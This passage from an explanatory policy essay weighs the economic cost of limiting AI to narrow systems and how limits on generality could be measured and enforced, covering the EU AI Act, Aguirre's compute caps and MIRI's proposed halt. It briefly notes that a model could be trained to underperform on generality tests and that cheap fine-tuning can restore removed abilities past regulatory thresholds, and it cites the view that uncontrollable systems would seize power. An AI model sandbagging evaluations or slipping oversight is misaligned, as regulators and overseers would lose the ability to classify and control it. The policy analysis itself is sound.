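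Sales figures also can't distinguish narrow products from narrow models. Menlo Ventures (2025), another investor, reports that companies bought 76 per cent of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53 per cent the year before. A lawyer who buys a contract checker has a narrow product, but the model underneath may well be general. The market evidence shows strong demand for general models, but not how many customers need their breadth.

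### What society would give up

Revenue is a poor measure of the value of narrow systems. AlphaFold's developers have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists can use for free. GraphCast's better forecasts benefit the farmers and airlines that change their plans because of them. Waymo charges for rides, but its fares don't include the value to other people of avoiding a crash, and the company's researchers report far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that innovation may return more than $20 to society for every dollar spent, counting health benefits and gains abroad.

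General models have clearer commercial results, but these are hard to interpret. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) covers more than 50,000 businesses, just over half of which paid for AI. The businesses that spent most on AI had more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while those that spent nothing had increased theirs by 15 per cent. Fast-growing companies probably buy more of most things, so AI may have caused only part of the difference.

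Forecasts of AI's total effect on growth differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. In the lowest, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth, or about 1.25 per cent to output after ten years. If that is right, even giving up all AI would sacrifice little output. In another, growth reaches 18 per cent a year, which would double the economy about every four years.

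Economists rarely estimate what narrow AI alone would be worth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, comes closest. This report for the research organisation RAND compares a Tool World, where AI consists of narrow systems that assist people, with an Agent World, where AI can do any job without supervision. In Agent World, total output is

Y = K^α [A(L_H + ωL_AI)]^(1 − α),

where K is physical capital, α is capital's share of output, A is the level of technology, L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work one agent does. Companies can create more agents by buying more computing power. In Tool World L_AI is zero, and AI can raise output only by helping human researchers to improve A. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations up to 2045, with different assumptions about how capable and cheap AI becomes.

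| World | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of simulations with explosive growth account for much of this gap. At the median growth rates, the ratio would be about 1.7.

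Even the lower figure would be a huge loss, but it isn't an estimate of the cost of narrowness, because Tool World limits both breadth and autonomy and the comparison doesn't separate their effects on growth. Tool World excludes broad systems that only answer questions and narrow ones that work by themselves. Sytsma's scenario therefore leaves out labour such as a self-driving lorry's, which probably makes it look poorer than a world with good narrow AI would be.

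Agent World, by contrast, is close to a best case. Sytsma assumes that people have solved the safety problems, that job losses cause no economic disruption, and that an agent can fully replace a person. Research suggests that earlier AI has mostly complemented workers. In one study Sytsma cites, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support staff resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour with an assistant built on a general language model. Their employer introduced the assistant in 2020 and 2021, so the result is weak evidence about how today's agents will affect jobs.

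Sytsma also calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on how much people dislike risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a real chance of human extinction. The trade-off also depends on how well narrow AI performs. *The AI Dilemma* extends a model by the economist Chad Jones that weighs growth against existential risk, and finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk from advanced AI. The same reasoning applies if narrow systems provide some of that growth.

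### Do most benefits need a general system?

Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from tools. *Keep the Future Human* argues that physicists who want better nuclear physics don't need an AI nuclear physicist, because they can do the physics themselves with good tools. Aguirre also points out that waiting is reversible. If some benefits do require more general systems, people can build those systems later, once they know how to do it safely.

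*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) suggests that restrictions could speed up some sciences. Leading companies devote a lot of money and computing power to AI that writes code and does AI research. If governments stopped only the work that helps AI improve itself, companies could spend more on biology or materials. The essay guesses that a model trained entirely for biology could be 10 to 100 times better at it than a general model built with the same resources, because learning one subject helps only a little with others. It acknowledges that people could misuse such a model to make viruses.

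No experiment supports the guess of 10 to 100. Specialized models have done very well on self-contained problems, but in programming, OpenAI's general model o3 outperformed a model that OpenAI had specialized for contests from an earlier general model. A biology model would need a lot of chemistry, statistics and programming to do research, so it might not be very narrow.

The main reply is that most work crosses domains. A biologist may need AlphaFold for an afternoon and then spend months reading papers, writing code to analyse experiments, ordering materials and applying for permission to run a trial. Office work also crosses domains. Aguirre says people can do these other steps, but Gwern argued that they then limit the speed of the whole project. This is also why Sytsma's Tool World grows so slowly.

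Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. In Restrepo's model, AI can do all valuable work, and companies eventually automate every bottleneck, after which output grows with computing power. If narrow systems left even one bottleneck to people, it would hold back the rest of the economy. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* draws a similar conclusion by comparing a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have blocked progress in many other technologies. The comparison assumes that AI will eventually replace human labour and drive nearly all growth, and it applies less well to a policy that still allows narrow AI.

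The cost of narrowness probably varies widely between fields. Weather forecasting would lose little, because its best systems are already narrow and people have time to use the results. A company that wants AI to run a whole research project or an accounts department would lose much more. Over a few years, society might keep many of the benefits people care about most, such as better drug design and safer cars, but the loss over several decades could be very large if the more optimistic forecasts for general AI are right.

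### Restraint by one company or country

A restriction that costs society little might ruin a company that adopts it alone. Suppose a restriction makes a coding assistant worth 5 per cent less to its users. If every developer adopts it, users lose that 5 per cent and the developers keep their customers. If only one company adopts it, its customers can switch to a rival and lose almost nothing, but the company may lose most of its sales.

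Businesses can switch AI providers fairly easily. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* finds that 27 per cent of the largest companies use a single main AI platform, while about half keep a short list of approved ones. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of businesses paying for AI rose from 16.7 to 30.6 per cent in one quarter. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* argues that pausing for safety research in such a market "looks like economic suicide" to the leading companies.

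Restricting a model to a narrow domain costs a company much less when the narrow model has other advantages. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a model with 360 million weights extracted relationships from text in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, without sending the text to a third party. A law firm might choose such a model to keep its files confidential, even if it gave no thought to AI safety.

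Countries face a similar problem with higher stakes. Sytsma's model contains only one economy, but it implies that a country with autonomous agents could grow far faster than a country without them, which could shift the balance of power. In the median simulation, if agents become able to multiply themselves a year sooner, the gain is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. A government that believed this would be reluctant to wait for other countries.

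Aguirre replies that a race to build uncontrollable systems gives the winner no security, because the systems would take power from whoever built them. Aguirre wants the United States to spend the money on controllable AI instead, including tools that rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure. This is a good argument for a government that expects to lose control of its most advanced systems, but it won't persuade one that expects to keep control or fears that a rival will.

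The cost of restraint also depends on what companies may still sell. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* points out that a ban on all advanced AI would destroy the leading companies' business, which gives them a strong incentive to break it. If they could still earn large profits from specialised systems, they would have less to gain from cheating. Some incentive would remain, though, because a company that secretly built a general system while its rivals complied would have that market to itself.

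## Could limits on generality be enforced?

To enforce a limit on generality, inspectors would have to tell a general system from a permitted narrow one. They could look at how much computation went into training, how well the system does on a wide range of tests, how many uses its developer intends, or how well it learns new tasks. Each measure misclassifies some systems.

### Four measures of generality

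Computation is the easiest to count. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic. For a language model with N weights that trains on D tokens, a common estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

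Total training compute doesn't show what a model learned, though. ESM3 works only with proteins, designing them and predicting their structures, yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) puts its training at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the amount at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general. The paper gives this figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights, but it probably belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion, because the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest.

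A general model can also look narrow when judged by its training computation. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, compared a Meta model with 90 billion weights to one with 7 billion that had learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model did slightly better, so a computation limit set between the two would separate models that are about equally general. Aguirre would add the computation used to train the source model to the total for the model that learned from it, which works if inspectors can identify the source.

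In a study for the Commission, Burden and colleagues propose measuring breadth directly by testing four abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score for each ability is the difficulty level at which it gets half the questions right. The model counts as general if its average score exceeds a threshold.

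| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 (90 billion weights) | 3.63 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | 3.68 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 picks out the models people intuitively consider general, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages just below 4.0, while the 14-billion-weight model passes. GPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything, yet it fails at every threshold they tried. The scores measure competence as well as breadth, so a mediocre generalist counts as narrow. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

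The number of intended uses a system has depends on how someone describes them. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) imagine a social media company that uses a language model to translate messages. Someone could describe the use as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token", and the model looks less general with each description. They prefer to count the tasks that outsiders can ask a system to do, but point out that a language model with trillions of weights then counts as specialised if its only function is to predict the next token.

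A developer's intended use is also weak evidence of how general the underlying model is. The Python company intends its assistant for only one use, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats a general model fine-tuned for one task as still general.

Aguirre's definition of strong generality includes a significant ability to learn new tasks. By this definition, GPT-4 is strongly general, while AlphaFold and self-driving cars are not. Aguirre also counts as strongly general MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and many video games without being given the rules. But a copy of MuZero trained on chess can't play Go, so engineers have to train a separate copy. MuZero's training method is general, but it produces very narrow systems. The definition could also make the opposite error by excluding a system that puts hundreds of specialist models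 behind one menu, which could do many jobs but couldn't learn new ones.

### What European law says

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model. The Act doesn't define significant generality, but one of its explanatory recitals says that a model with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should normally qualify.

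The European Commission has added a more practical test, described in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model for transcription or weather forecasting can exceed that threshold and still be too specialised to count, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains, while a smaller model with broad abilities can count. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

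The EU AI Act allows general-purpose models but places duties on their providers. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

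Only general-purpose models can fall into the systemic-risk class, and ESM3 doesn't count as one because it doesn't generate human language. It is therefore exempt from the extra duties for that class. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though this assessment is subjective and they cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much risk. If Qureshi and colleagues are right, the law exempts a dangerous model from these duties because it is narrow. Aguirre would avoid this by putting an expert virology system in a stricter class even if it were narrow and passive.

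Other countries' rules cover different models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that South Korea's computation threshold is higher than the EU's, so some models fall in the EU's systemic-risk class but not in Korea's. Singapore's framework covers models that generate content, so it includes a small image generator but excludes a general model that doesn't generate content.

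### Aguirre's caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre would first have developers report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips together run at that speed, and they would need about four months to perform 10^25 operations.

In March 2025, Aguirre proposed that governments set hard caps on computation of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second. No trained system had used that much at the time. Chips could help enforce the caps by needing regular permission to keep running. An inspector could also check where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

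These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, and Aguirre admits they are too high to stop all dangerous general systems. They also wouldn't make models narrow. Aguirre expects a developer with a fixed budget might spend half on general pretraining and half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman at those tasks and close to human level at everything else.

Generality itself matters in the other two parts of the scheme. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm the system does even if they were not careless. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor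 that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Licensing would depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
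| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. A system with all three properties would be legal if its developer could provide the guarantees. Nobody can yet do that for large neural networks, so in practice the rule would ban any that have all three properties.

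The exemption for narrow systems covers only systems designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. The Python company would probably not get it, because its assistant started as a general model. The assistant would also count as autonomous if a customer could easily turn it into an agent, and anyone with a command line could. If it also writes code as well as an expert, the company might need the full set of guarantees for a product it advertises as narrow.

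### Proposals for an international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's much stricter plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

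Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose a limit on training compute. They compare it to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, since both set a numerical limit, which leaves less room for argument. The compute limit is low enough to rule out training another DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

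People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe. Someone would therefore still have to judge whether a system was narrow and harmless. For example, the largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is slightly over the limit, so officials would have to decide whether it was medical technology or a possible weapons tool.

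The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it "will be done safely and controllably". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, which shows that the idea has wide appeal. However, the statement sets no numerical thresholds, and its signatories did not have to agree on how to measure superintelligence or enforce a prohibition.

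| Law or proposal | What it forbids | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No level of generality | General models whose providers meet their duties |
| Aguirre | Systems above the caps; highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems without guarantees | Narrow, weak or passive systems, with more checks on stronger ones |
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs and approved exceptions |
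| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until the two conditions are met | All weaker AI, including today's general models |

None of these would require AI to be narrow. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP on text about everything is weaker than one trained with 10^26, but it covers much the same subjects.

### How an approved system could change

A developer could get approval for a narrow system that later becomes more general. Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to make it more general. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this figure is a stand-in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

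It is a poor stand-in for restoring something a developer removed. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on biology, they used about 1/1,800 as much text as in the original training, which is about 600 times less than a third. MIRI's plan has a similar gap. It caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, but training a model with 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes only

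6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* also considers measuring how much a model's abilities or answers have changed. This could show that a small modification was important, provided regulators knew about it and tested the right subject.

Customers can also extend a model's abilities without training it. Burden and colleagues point out that web search gives a model information it lacked and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic, so regulators should decide which tools a model has when they test it. A system that keeps notes from each job may also gradually learn to do new ones. Drexler's plan to restore each specialist to its saved state after every job would prevent this, but customers often want an assistant that remembers them.

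Models that are each within the limits can exceed them when they work together. Aguirre therefore counts all the computation behind an answer, including the training of every model involved. If ten models that each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train work on one answer, their training adds up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the cap. This rule is sensible in principle but would be hard to apply when the models belong to different companies, as they could in the agent networks that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

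Releasing a model's weights makes later control very difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit by mid-2025. Many of these models have published weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them. Aguirre would not exempt open models and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard that can be removed. By that standard, a developer could publish a narrow model only if it would stay narrow after determined fine-tuning.

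### Policy in December 2026

No government or leading laboratory appears to limit generality itself. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Despite its name, the accord is not aimed specifically at superintelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

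Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding rules but opposes a general pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

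These measures concern how safely and how fast companies develop general models, and a company could comply with all of them while making its models broader. Moonshot came somewhat closer to restricting a model's generality when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but it restricted only one domain in an otherwise general-purpose model.

### Competition and concentration of power

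The most common objection to strict limits is that rivals would ignore them. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that an agreement doesn't need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and restrain the rest. This is plausible for now because few companies can make these chips.

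Limits on generality would become harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. A ban on research would also be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out what thousands of researchers were working on.

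Another objection is that this enforcement system would give governments too much power. Officials would know where the world's AI chips were, inspect the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence would be worse because one to ten people might control it. They also argue that shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the risk of government abuse. Aguirre's version is less intrusive because inspectors could monitor how much computation a company uses without seeing its data or models.

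The reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting broad surveillance to prevent something that might not happen. Limits on new training would also favour companies that already have powerful models. Under MIRI's plan, the owners of a model above the limit could keep selling it, while a new company could not train one as capable. Newcomers could adapt models with published weights, which would help them somewhat, but published weights also make the limits harder to enforce.
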